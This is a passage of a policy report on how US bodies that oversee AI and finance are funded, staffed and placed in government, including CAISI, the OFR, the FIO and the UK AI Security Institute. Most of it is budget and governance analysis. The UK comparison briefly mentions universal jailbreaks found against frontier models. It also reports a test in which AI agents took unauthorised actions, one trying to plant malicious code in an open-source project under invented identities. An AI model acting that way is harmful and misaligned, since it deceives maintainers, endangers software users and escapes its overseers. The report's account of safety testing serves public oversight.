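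CAISI could have checked this by giving Amazon's prompts to Fable and to other public models and comparing the answers. Nobody has said publicly that it did so before the restriction. Officials also left little time for such a check, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent procedure for reproducing reported jailbreaks and judging their severity. No such procedure existed in June, so CAISI had no established point at which to join the discussion.

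### GPT-5.6

Much less is known about the administration's decision to delay and then approve the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the case adds little to the evidence from Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI was peripheral to this decision too. There seems to be no public record of which officials asked for the delay, what CAISI had tested by then or whether its results affected the approval. OpenAI's safety report on the model lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is consistent with CAISI having played a small part, but CAISI could have reported its findings to OpenAI in confidence.

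The two episodes may still have made developers more willing to cooperate with government testers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the President's June executive order. But the NSA may gain more from this threat than CAISI does, because the NSA decides which models the process covers.

### The halt to publication

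On the day Anthropic released Fable, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The pause was to last while the government implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains that the order had favoured other agencies, reportedly because some officials wanted national security work on AI to stay with the traditional security agencies.

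The case for keeping the NSA's benchmark secret also applies to some of CAISI's reports, since a report on models' hacking abilities could show an attacker which model to steal. But this does not justify halting every assessment, because CAISI could leave out sensitive details or delay publication until the developer had fixed a flaw. The case for secrecy is weakest for downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, which attackers can already test themselves.

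Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement and thought the two agencies should work together. But he argued that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's published tests, which also show the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which leaves room for classified work.

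Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research by 8 November, although in October it joined two security agencies in publishing advice on controlling AI agents. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The length of the pause casts doubt on the original explanation, since the government had finished the order's testing framework by 1 August.

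An advisory office that cannot publish can influence only the people who agree to listen to it in private. The Office of Financial Research's study of asset managers met resistance in 2013, but because the study was public, the managers' regulator had to address its argument. CAISI has no comparable way to appeal to a wider audience when officials ignore it. Secrecy also makes its work less reliable, because outside experts cannot repeat its tests and point out mistakes.

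Others can also cite CAISI in support of their own positions without being contradicted. Kessler referred to CAISI when he defended the restriction on Fable, and Anthropic cited it as evidence that Fable's safeguards had been strong all along. Both statements could be true, but outsiders cannot check either without a published assessment.

### The British comparison

UK AISI has no power to regulate developers either, but it has published detailed results on the same models. In May 2026 it reported testing a newer version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to CNAS, the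 institute needed only six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that unlocks many kinds of forbidden request.

Developers give the British institute's work a prominent place in their system cards, the long safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable and Mythos has four sections under UK AISI's name, covering the model's hacking skills, the strength of its safeguards, its behaviour and how far outsiders can monitor its reasoning. No section heading names CAISI. CAISI may still have contributed, since Anthropic says the US government helped to test the safeguards before launch.

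Anthropic launched Fable despite UK AISI's findings, though it may have strengthened the safeguards further first. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. The institute seems to influence how developers protect their models more than whether they release them.

The British institute has closer connections within government than CAISI does. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, and contributes to regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the institute would probably already have someone in Downing Street if a serious warning about a model arrived there. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence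 agency, became the institute's interim director.

But UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill as much as CAISI does. In September 2026 people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong points out that only weeks earlier the institute had reported embarrassing results from its cyber tests. AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

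The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, so the tests did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic still acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. The tests therefore helped change a developer's practices. They may also have led the institute to lose early access to the next model, but nobody has shown a connection.

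### Money, access, publication or politics?

Money explains part of the difference between the two institutions. UK AISI has several times CAISI's budget and staff, and searching for jailbreaks takes many hours of skilled work. A larger CAISI would probably find more flaws and appear more often in system cards. But CAISI's smaller size does not explain why its director was apparently missing from the calls on 12 June, since officials could have included him at no cost.

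Lack of access does not explain this well, given the terms of CAISI's agreements with five leading developers. The British institute, by contrast, recently did not get access to a major model that selected American organisations can use.

The gap existed before the publication halt, which has widened it. Anthropic's system card came out on the same day as the first news of the halt, so Anthropic must have written most of it while CAISI was still free to publish. CAISI may have chosen to share its findings with developers privately, or it may have had fewer findings to share.

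The British system of government probably helps UK AISI, whose staff have a direct route to the prime minister. But the comparison with CAISI is too favourable to UK AISI, which has never faced a decision like the one on Fable. Because the US government could shut down a leading company's product with a letter, cabinet secretaries, security agencies, a large investor and the President all became involved. Nobody was obliged to consult CAISI, so it was easy to crowd out. If the British government had the same power over the same companies, UK AISI's advice might be crowded out too.

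## How funding shapes what an office can do

The source of an office's money matters as well as the amount, because whoever controls the budget can shrink the office without changing its legal powers. CAISI receives an appropriation, money that Congress usually grants one year at a time. Large banks fund the OFR through a compulsory fee called an assessment. The FIO gets a share of the general budget for the Treasury's central offices.

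| Office | Source of money | Who sets the sum | Who pays | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yearly appropriation | Congress | Taxpayers | Congress, by granting less |
| OFR | Assessments on industry | The Treasury | Large banks | The Treasury at any time; Congress by changing the law |
| FIO | Share of a general Treasury budget | Congress sets the total; the Treasury divides it | Taxpayers | The Treasury or Congress |

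CAISI is the most exposed of the three to Congress. Its opponents could leave its money out of a spending bill without having to pass a law against it.

The FIO's funding is harder to see from outside. Congress gave the Treasury's central offices $287.6 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 (federal fiscal years begin the previous October), and the President has requested $301.3 million for fiscal 2027, according to the *FY 2027 Treasury Executive Summary*. That total covers many offices, so the Treasury could halve the FIO's budget even while the account grew. Congress could bar the Treasury from spending any of the money on the FIO, but members would first have to single out a small office in a large budget.

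### How the OFR's fees work

Twice a year the Treasury works out how much money the OFR and the FSOC will need. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculation of assessment basis*, the sum must cover their operating costs for the next six months and their capital costs for the next year. It also covers some of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's costs in preparing to wind up failing financial companies. To set the fee rate, the Treasury divides this sum by the total assets of the companies that have to pay.

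For April to September 2025, the Treasury needed $56.76 million from companies with $20.4 trillion in assets, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Treasury's Assessment Program*. The rate was therefore about $2.78 per million dollars of assets, so a bank with $1 trillion in assets paid about $2.78 million for the half-year.

Since 2018 the fee has applied to banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets, to any bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and to non-bank companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) currently has no non-bank companies designated for that supervision, so banks pay the entire fee.

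Allen recounts that the campaigners who proposed the OFR wanted it to fund itself and be free from political influence. Congress gave them the industry fee but left the Treasury in charge of it. The Treasury also decides which companies have to pay and which of their assets count.

Even sequestration, Congress's automatic spending cuts, barely affects the OFR. It withheld $5.4 million from the office in fiscal 2025, about 6% of that year's fees, and the office got the same amount back the following year.

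### Attempts in Congress to close the OFR

Because the OFR does not need a yearly vote on its funding, its opponents have to change the law to cut off its money, and so far they have failed. In 2017 the House passed a broader bill that would have abolished the office, but the Senate did not pass it. According to Brookings, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced bills to abolish the office in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

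The first Trump administration instead proposed making the Office of Financial Research (OFR) depend on yearly appropriations from fiscal 2021 to "impose appropriate Congressional oversight", according to the office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Report and Plan FY 2020*. That would also have required legislation. The OFR was still receiving no annual appropriations at the time of the FY 2022 edition.

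The OFR faced its most serious threat in 2025, when House Republicans put a provision against it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending law. Brookings describes the provision as a sharp limit on the office's budget, while Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) says it would have "essentially" eliminated the office. Both descriptions could be accurate if the limit left too little money to run the office.

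Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts it to provisions that mainly concern federal revenue and spending. Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, ruled that the provision could not stay in the bill. Her ruling concerned procedure, so Congress could still abolish the OFR through an ordinary law.

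Cruz and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that the office duplicated other agencies' work, as Representative Wagner had in 2017. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) notes that the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board also publish reports on financial stability. Other Republicans said the FSOC could do its own research. Cruz also complained that nobody properly oversaw the office's fees.

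None of those reports replaces the Office of Financial Research's (OFR's) data on the repo market, however. The OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* says that its newest collection made more than $5 trillion of repo visible to regulators, on top of the $7 trillion they could already see. If the FSOC took over the research, someone would still have to collect and check these data.

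Cruz had a stronger point about oversight, since banks cannot refuse to pay the fee and no elected body votes on it. But several bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, also work without yearly appropriations. Abolishing the OFR is also a drastic remedy, since Congress could cap the fee instead.

The letter that former officials and others sent to Congress in June 2025 opposed this provision. Its more than 50 signatories included two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, and Simon Johnson, who had earlier criticized the OFR. They argued that financial crises are very expensive and slow to recover from. If a crisis costs the economy $1 trillion, an office that costs $100 million a year pays for itself by lowering the annual chance of a crisis by one hundredth of a percentage point. But nobody has shown that the OFR lowers the chance by even that much,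 and the same calculation would justify almost any small office that claimed to prevent crises.

### How the Treasury cut the OFR

The Treasury was able to cut the OFR without a vote in Congress. The table shows the office's spending and staff, taken from its yearly budget documents. Staff are counted in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half the year count as one.

| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | Staff |
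|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 94.9 | 208 |
| 2017 | 89.2 | 219 |
| 2018 | 76.0 | 185 |
| 2019 | 75.3 (estimate) | 96 |
| 2020 | 63.1 | 102 |
| 2021 | 70.5 | 111 |
| 2022 | 76.7 | 119 |
| 2023 | 98.9 | 134 |
| 2024 | 119.1 | 162 |
| 2025 | 100.5 | 189 |
| 2026 | 85.5 (estimate) | 72 (estimate) |
| 2027 | 62.0 (estimate) | 72 (estimate) |

In January 2018 managers told staff at the Office of Financial Research (OFR) that job cuts were coming. The administration wanted to cut the office's budget by a quarter, to about $76 million, according to Mortgage Professional America's *The Office of Financial Research was created in the wake of the*. The office later laid off 40 people. A Treasury spokesman said the aim was "a more efficient organization with a stronger workforce and culture". By 2019 the OFR had fewer than half as many staff as in 2016.

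The Biden administration rebuilt the office, again without needing Congress to approve the money. Spending rose by almost 90% between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024. The fee therefore protects the office only as long as Treasury officials want it to be strong.

#### Settling the figures for 2025 and 2026

Published accounts give different figures for the latest cuts, mostly because they count from different dates. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans to shrink office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reported a further 30% cut after the office had halved in 2025, while Government Executive reported a total cut of 64%. Both described a plan to reduce the OFR to 70 employees. The 30% is measured from about 100 employees in March 2026, and the 64% from 196 when President Trump returned to office.

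The figure of 196 seems to be a budget estimate. The Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026* estimated that the office would use 196 full-time equivalents and spend $110.7 million in fiscal 2025, after an earlier plan for 231 and $124.6 million. It actually used 189 and spent $100.5 million. The office's annual report, which Kutler quotes, gives 188 employees in October 2024, 205 in January 2025 and 109 at the end of September 2025. The yearly average of 189 stayed high because most of the employees who left didn't leave until well into the year.

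The OFR planned to keep 70 employees of its own in 2026 and to rely on two lawyers from the Treasury's general counsel, so its staffing target appears as both 70 and 72.

The 2025 staff cuts came through voluntary departures because lawsuits repeatedly delayed the layoffs. About 30% of the staff accepted "deferred resignation", which gave them several months of paid leave before they left the government, and others left in the usual way. The Treasury then sent formal layoff notices on 2 March 2026 and expected the layoffs to take effect by mid-May. The budget documents confirm the target of 72 and the money for severance pay, but their figures for fiscal 2026 are estimates and do not show how many people remained after May.

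The estimate of 72 employees for all of fiscal 2026 is probably too low. If the office had 100 employees until mid-May and 70 afterwards, the average for the year would be about 89. The OFR had warned that delays to the restructuring could add the equivalent of 16 people, for a total of 88.

Managers at the Office of Financial Research (OFR) told employees that the layoffs were necessary because the Treasury had decided to cut the office's budget. This explains little, since the Treasury sets that budget. The OFR's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* says that the office reduced its budget "to align with the Administration’s goals". A current employee told Government Executive that the real aim was to avoid having risks pointed out. The motive remains unclear, but the Treasury's cuts went far deeper than any Congress had been willing to enact.

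### What the OFR spends per employee

The final figures for 2025 and the OFR's breakdown of its costs indicate that its remaining staff were less lavishly funded than the estimates usually quoted in the press might suggest. On those estimates, spending per employee more than doubled, from about $565,000 in fiscal 2025 ($110.7 million for 196 staff) to about $1.19 million in fiscal 2026 ($85.5 million for 72).

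| | 2025 actual | 2026 estimate | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff costs ($ million) | 57.7 | 47.4 | 23.9 |
| Other costs ($ million) | 42.8 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Full-time equivalents | 189 | 72 | 72 |
| Spending per full-time equivalent | $532,000 | $1,188,000 | $861,000 |

The 2026 budget includes $23.5 million, more than a quarter of the total, for the one-time costs of cutting staff, such as severance pay and payments for unused leave. Without these costs, spending is about $861,000 per employee in 2026, the same as the estimate for 2027.

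That is still about 60% more than in 2025, because the OFR expects to cut staff costs by 59% between 2025 and 2027 but spending on contractors, equipment, supplies and other outside costs by only 11%. Much of this outside spending is the same whether 70 or 190 people use what it buys. When a research office loses most of its staff, its costs therefore fall by a smaller proportion than the number of people who can analyse the data.

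The cuts also fell heavily on the part of the office whose work other agencies duplicate least. The Data Center and the Technology Center, which collect, check and store the data, go from 97 full-time equivalents to 32. The research centre goes from 40 to 24. The office has kept millions of dollars for contractors, who may do some of the work of the lost staff. But it has already shut down the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a computing platform it launched in 2023 so analysts from different regulators could work on the same data.

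The OFR's performance measures barely reflect any of this. In fiscal 2025 it updated 99% of its public monitors and answered every research request from the FSOC on time. This shows that the OFR is punctual, but it could meet the same targets with shorter answers. However, one measure, the number of times regulators wrote financial data standards into their rules, fell from seven in fiscal 2024 to zero in 2025. The OFR attributes the drop to the administration's policy of deregulation.

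### Who saves money

Banks pay for the OFR, so cutting its spending lowers their fees but does not save general tax money. The Treasury needed $23.68 million from them for April to September 2026, and the fee rate fell to about $1.11 per million dollars of assets, the lowest since the fees began in 2012. A bank with $1 trillion in assets would pay $1.11 million for the half-year, about $1.66 million less than a year before. Some of the reduction may come from money left over from earlier years.

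Senator Elizabeth Warren told Government Executive that the cuts were "a giveaway to Wall Street" at a time when credit markets were showing signs of strain. That overstates the importance of the fees, because $1.66 million is trivial to a bank of that size. Banks could gain more if a weaker OFR found fewer reasons to regulate them, but they also use its data and standards.

### Existing in law and being able to work

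The Office of Technology Assessment is a clear American example of an office that still exists in law but has no staff or budget. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise lawmakers on science and technology. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped its funding and the office closed, but Congress did not repeal the statute. Lawmakers could therefore reopen it by appropriating money, though attempts to do so have failed.

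The OFR still has staff, but its statute protects little more than its existence. The law requires the office to have a data centre and a research centre, both of which the Treasury has kept, but does not set how many people work in them. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the OFR said it was cutting its purchases of data, contractors and technology to meet its "minimum statutory requirements". *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, an American Banker opinion article by a co-author of the letter to Congress, warned that the Treasury's plan would do nearly as much harm as the provision the parliamentarian had blocked.

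A January 2026 bill from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, would guarantee the OFR at least $124.6 million a year, rising with labour costs, and give its director sole control of the budget and staffing (Congress.wiki, *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act*, 2026). That sum matches the OFR's original plan for fiscal 2025. The bill would prevent the Treasury from repeating its recent cuts, but it would also put an unelected director in charge of a compulsory fee, which would strengthen Cruz's complaint about oversight. The bill would help the office less while it has no confirmed director.

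### CAISI's budget

Unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, CAISI has staff and a programme of tests but no founding statute. Its budget is also small for an office that monitors some of the world's richest companies. Its funding stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, while the models it has to test became far more capable.

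CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies improve their computer systems. Transformer estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, counting the loan as spread over two years. Even after its cuts, the OFR plans to spend about four times as much in fiscal 2027. A loan is a poor basis for hiring because it runs out and an agency normally has to repay at least part of it.

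Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to recruit them to serve in government for limited periods. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also supported a larger budget.

Even so, the House bill that would give CAISI a basis in law provides only $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told the same hearing that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million". He had proposed that sum in an amendment and then withdrawn it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact amount needed. Transformer gives a more practical reason, which is that a House rule bars such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, set at $20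 million for CAISI. Both may have played a part.

Congress normally authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another. The bill would authorise up to $20 million for CAISI, twice its present appropriation, but supporters would still have to persuade Congress to provide the money each year.

UK AISI's budget is about six times CAISI's according to some published comparisons, and about eight times according to others. They probably differ mainly because they count CAISI's loan differently. Transformer's figure of "almost six times" fits a CAISI budget of $15 million, including the loan, and implies a British budget of somewhat less than $90 million. Dividing that by CAISI's $10 million appropriation alone gives a ratio of between eight and nine. Exchange rates and different financial years could explain the remaining difference.

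Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If its budget is almost six times as large, it may have up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on higher salaries or more computing power.

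## Leadership, staff and place in government

When people call a government office independent, they may mean that nobody can dismiss its director over an unwelcome finding, that the director controls its budget and staff, or that it can publish without someone else's permission. An office can have one of these without the others. For example, a director with complete job security may have no staff, and a well-staffed office may still need a cabinet secretary's approval for every report.

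The OFR has the most legal freedom in what its director tells Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the director testifies to two committees every year, and no other official may demand to see the testimony first. The director must state that the views are personal and may differ from the President's. The director can also send Congress extra reports on financial stability and need only notify the FSOC. The ban on advance review covers only testimony, so the Treasury can still ask to read the office's research papers, or its annual report on threats to the financial system, before publication.

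The law gives the director "sole discretion" over how to carry out the office's duties, but weaker control over its budget and staff. The director must consult the Treasury Secretary on the budget, the number of employees and their pay. The law does not specify who prevails if the two disagree, though the cuts of 2018 and 2026 suggest that the Secretary does.

| Office | Protection from dismissal | Control over budget and staff | Freedom to publish |
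|---|---|---|---|
| OFR | None beyond a six-year term | Director, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary | Strong for testimony to Congress, weaker for other work |
| FIO | Civil service rules | Treasury Secretary | Must report to Congress every year, but works under the Secretary's direction |
| CAISI | No statutory protection | Commerce Department, within the sum Congress grants | No guarantee; officials halted its model reports in June 2026 |

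### Who has run the OFR

The OFR director's six-year term is longer than a president's, so in principle a director can serve under presidents of both parties. The office has had two Senate-confirmed directors, and neither served the full six years.

Richard Berner helped set up the office, but the Senate did not confirm him until the start of 2013, almost two and a half years after the Dodd-Frank Act. Under him the OFR published its study of asset managers and promoted the legal entity identifier. It also built the Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor, the "heat map" of weaknesses in the financial system. According to Allen, the monitor tracked six kinds of risk: macroeconomic, market, credit, solvency and leverage, funding and liquidity, and contagion. It also looked at how these risks affected one another. A rise in corporate debt, for example, is more dangerous if the lenders depend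 on short-term funding.

Berner left at the end of 2017, about a year before the end of his term. Ken Phelan, a Treasury official, then served as acting head for 18 months while Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin cut the office's staff and budget. One of Mnuchin's advisers, Craig Phillips, told employees, "If you're not happy here, you should leave." Allen notes that the OFR's own management asked for the smaller budget, but Phelan came from the department that wanted the cuts.

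Dino Falaschetti, who had worked on legislation to repeal the office, became director in June 2019. That year the OFR last updated the vulnerabilities monitor, its most visible attempt to say where the next crisis might start. It is unclear whether Phelan or Falaschetti decided to abandon it. Falaschetti did not dismantle what remained of the office, however. The OFR started its first regular repo collection four months after he arrived and began publishing repo data in 2020.

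Ron Borzekowski, President Biden's nominee for director of the Office of Financial Research, promised Senator Warren in 2023 that he would use all the office's tools, but the Senate never confirmed him. James Martin was acting director as of June 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Office of Financial Research*. By December 2025, the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council referred to an official "performing the duties" of the director, a phrase agencies often use when the legal time limit on acting service, usually 210 days, has run out.

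The OFR had no confirmed director during either its best recent period, when its budget grew and it completed its 2024 rule on uncleared repo trades, or its worst, when it lost most of its staff. The Treasury's attitude therefore seems to matter more than whether the director is confirmed. A confirmed director might still have made the latest cuts more awkward by opposing them in testimony that the Treasury could not edit. An acting head has the same legal right to speak but can be replaced at any time without Senate approval.

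### The FIO's director

The Treasury Secretary appoints the director of the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) without Senate confirmation. The law reserves the post for a career member of the senior civil service. Such officials normally keep their jobs when a new president takes office, and managers need grounds such as misconduct or poor performance to remove them. Steven Seitz, who became director during the first Trump administration, stayed on under Biden.

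The FIO's director therefore has more legal protection than the OFR's, despite holding a less senior post. This protects the director's employment more than their influence, because the Secretary directs the office's work, allocates its money and can move a career official to another job.

Skipping confirmation also makes a long vacancy less likely, but senators lose the chance to question a nominee or extract a promise, as Warren did from Borzekowski.

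### What a fixed term is worth after *Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed him to do so only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he claimed none of these. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, so anyone who exercises it for him must answer to him and be removable at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners. It had already struck down similar protections for the directors of two single-director agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021.

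The decision changes little for the OFR's director, because the statute never limited the President's reasons for removing the director. It sets a six-year term, but courts have long read such terms as allowing dismissal. The Court's opinion describes a similar arrangement that James Madison proposed in 1789 for the Comptroller of the Treasury, who would serve a fixed number of years "unless sooner removed by the President" and would need the Senate's consent for another term.

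A fixed term still gives the Senate a regular chance to review the office's leadership and makes an early dismissal more conspicuous. The OFR's director may also stay on after the six-year term ends until the Senate confirms a successor, which avoids an automatic vacancy.

The Court did not rule out Congress now giving the head of a non-regulatory office real protection. It said that some offices may have no executive power, and cited an earlier case that separated the power to go to court from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An office that only tested products and published the results might qualify.

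The OFR would not easily fit this description, because its data rules bind private firms and it can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". CAISI would fit better because it has no compulsory powers. No court has yet decided the point, but if lower courts take this view, each power Congress gives an office to demand information will weaken the case for protecting its head from removal.

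The Court's exception for the Federal Reserve is unlikely to help an office created in 2010 or 2023. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks.

The FIO's director may have more to lose from *Slaughter*. The ruling did not directly address ordinary civil servants or officials appointed by a department head, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it may affect civil service protections. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the President direct control over almost every federal employee.

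Congress can still influence offices through procedure, such as by requiring Senate confirmation or a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present for a board to act. A quorum rule restrains an agency that might abuse its powers, but it would suit an advisory board badly because a president could silence the board by leaving its seats empty.

### Three heads of CAISI in 2026

CAISI changed leaders faster than the OFR did. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became its director in April 2026 and held the post for only four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. White House officials were worried about his connections to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The administration was in a dispute with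 Anthropic at the time, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons.

The White House's objection reflects a reasonable concern, since a director who has worked for a developer may go easy on it. But giving up his shares removed Burns's most direct conflict, and he had also worked for OpenAI, another company he would be testing. If bias towards a former employer had been the main worry, that job should have counted against him too. The reports mention only Anthropic, which suggests that the dispute mattered more.

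Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. The OFR's statute bars its director from running a financial regulator at the same time, but no equivalent rule applies to CAISI. Because NIST is a large measurement agency, its head can give CAISI only part of the working week.

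The turnover seems to have hurt the centre's standing more than its technical work. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research in July. But the centre also needs someone to represent it when officials meet at short notice. When officials decided to restrict Anthropic's Fable in June, Fall had been in the post for only about two months and was apparently not on the calls about it.

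### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the report, they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

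Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried, does not name the office. The arrangement may be a looser form of the October plan, or it may be separate.

Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He pointed to the leading roles of Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

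Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the President. Its obscurity in the Commerce Department has not helped it. Kratsios had already told Congress that CAISI could use more resources. The British institute also shows that a testing office can have close ties to the head of government and still publish its results.

The closer relationship did not begin in October, so there is already some evidence on how well it works. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. If that is right, the centre already had two managers at the White House when the government restricted Fable. Cairncross took part in the discussions that day, yet CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect. The administration also stopped CAISI from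 publishing its model reports that month, and by November the centre had not resumed publishing them. So far, CAISI has given up some independence without an obvious gain in influence.

Informal co-management is a weak test, though, and three people based at the White House might hear about a decision in time to affect it. Congress would also keep some oversight of CAISI after the move, since both of its White House managers hold Senate-confirmed posts and can testify. But the move would take experienced people away from a small centre and leave CAISI's staff without anything like the OFR director's right to testify to Congress without prior review.

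### Choosing a parent department

An office tends to adopt the priorities of the department that houses it, because the department controls its promotions, budget and access to senior officials. Some of the OFR's critics argued that its position inside the Treasury politicised it and made it beholden to the financial industry. Allen recommends moving the office out of the Treasury. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into an agency of its own within the department. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that some members of the House have also considered the Energy, Defense and State departments.

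| Parent | What it could offer | Where its mission would pull the office |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement expertise; no power to punish the developers it tests | Towards repeatable tests and voluntary standards |
| Elsewhere in Commerce | A shorter route to the Secretary and the export control bureau | Towards American sales and competitiveness |
| Energy | National security expertise; supercomputers | Towards weapons risks and the department's own AI projects |
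| Defense | Expertise in military uses of AI; classified facilities | Towards military usefulness and secrecy |
| State | Experience in international negotiations | Towards foreign models and agreements |
| Separate agency | No parent department's mission to serve | Towards defending its own budget |

NIST is well suited to testing models. Its scientists are used to documenting methods so that others can repeat them, and developers can share an unreleased model without giving it to a regulator. The disadvantage is that CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Department's leaders, so an urgent warning has to pass through several officials before it reaches senior decision-makers.

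Moving CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department would shorten that route but would not remove the conflict created by the department's mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity". An evaluation that delayed a leading American model could cost the country sales. The department's export control bureau, which acted against Fable on other grounds, could act on CAISI's findings, but developers might then share less with the testers. The campaigners for the OFR made a related argument for keeping research separate from regulation.

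The Energy Department has more technical resources than the other candidates. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the firms whose models it would test. The Defense Department has a similar problem because it is a customer of AI companies. During its dispute with Anthropic over what the military could do with the company's models, few people would have trusted a Pentagon evaluation of Anthropic's safeguards. A security department would probably also classify more of the work. That would be sensible for tests of weapons knowledge, but it would hide results on fraud or privacy that the public could safely see.

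A separate agency would avoid these pulls, but it would have no cabinet secretary to defend it. The Chemical Safety Board, which is separate, has operated with empty seats and faced repeated proposals to end its funding. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the head of a separate agency as easily as an official inside a department, at least if the agency has any compulsory powers. Separation is therefore useful more for giving the agency a single mission and a clear voice than for protecting it from the White House.

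None of this is likely to happen soon. Transformer expects CAISI to stay in NIST for now, and the bill calls only for a study.

### Hiring people who understand the models

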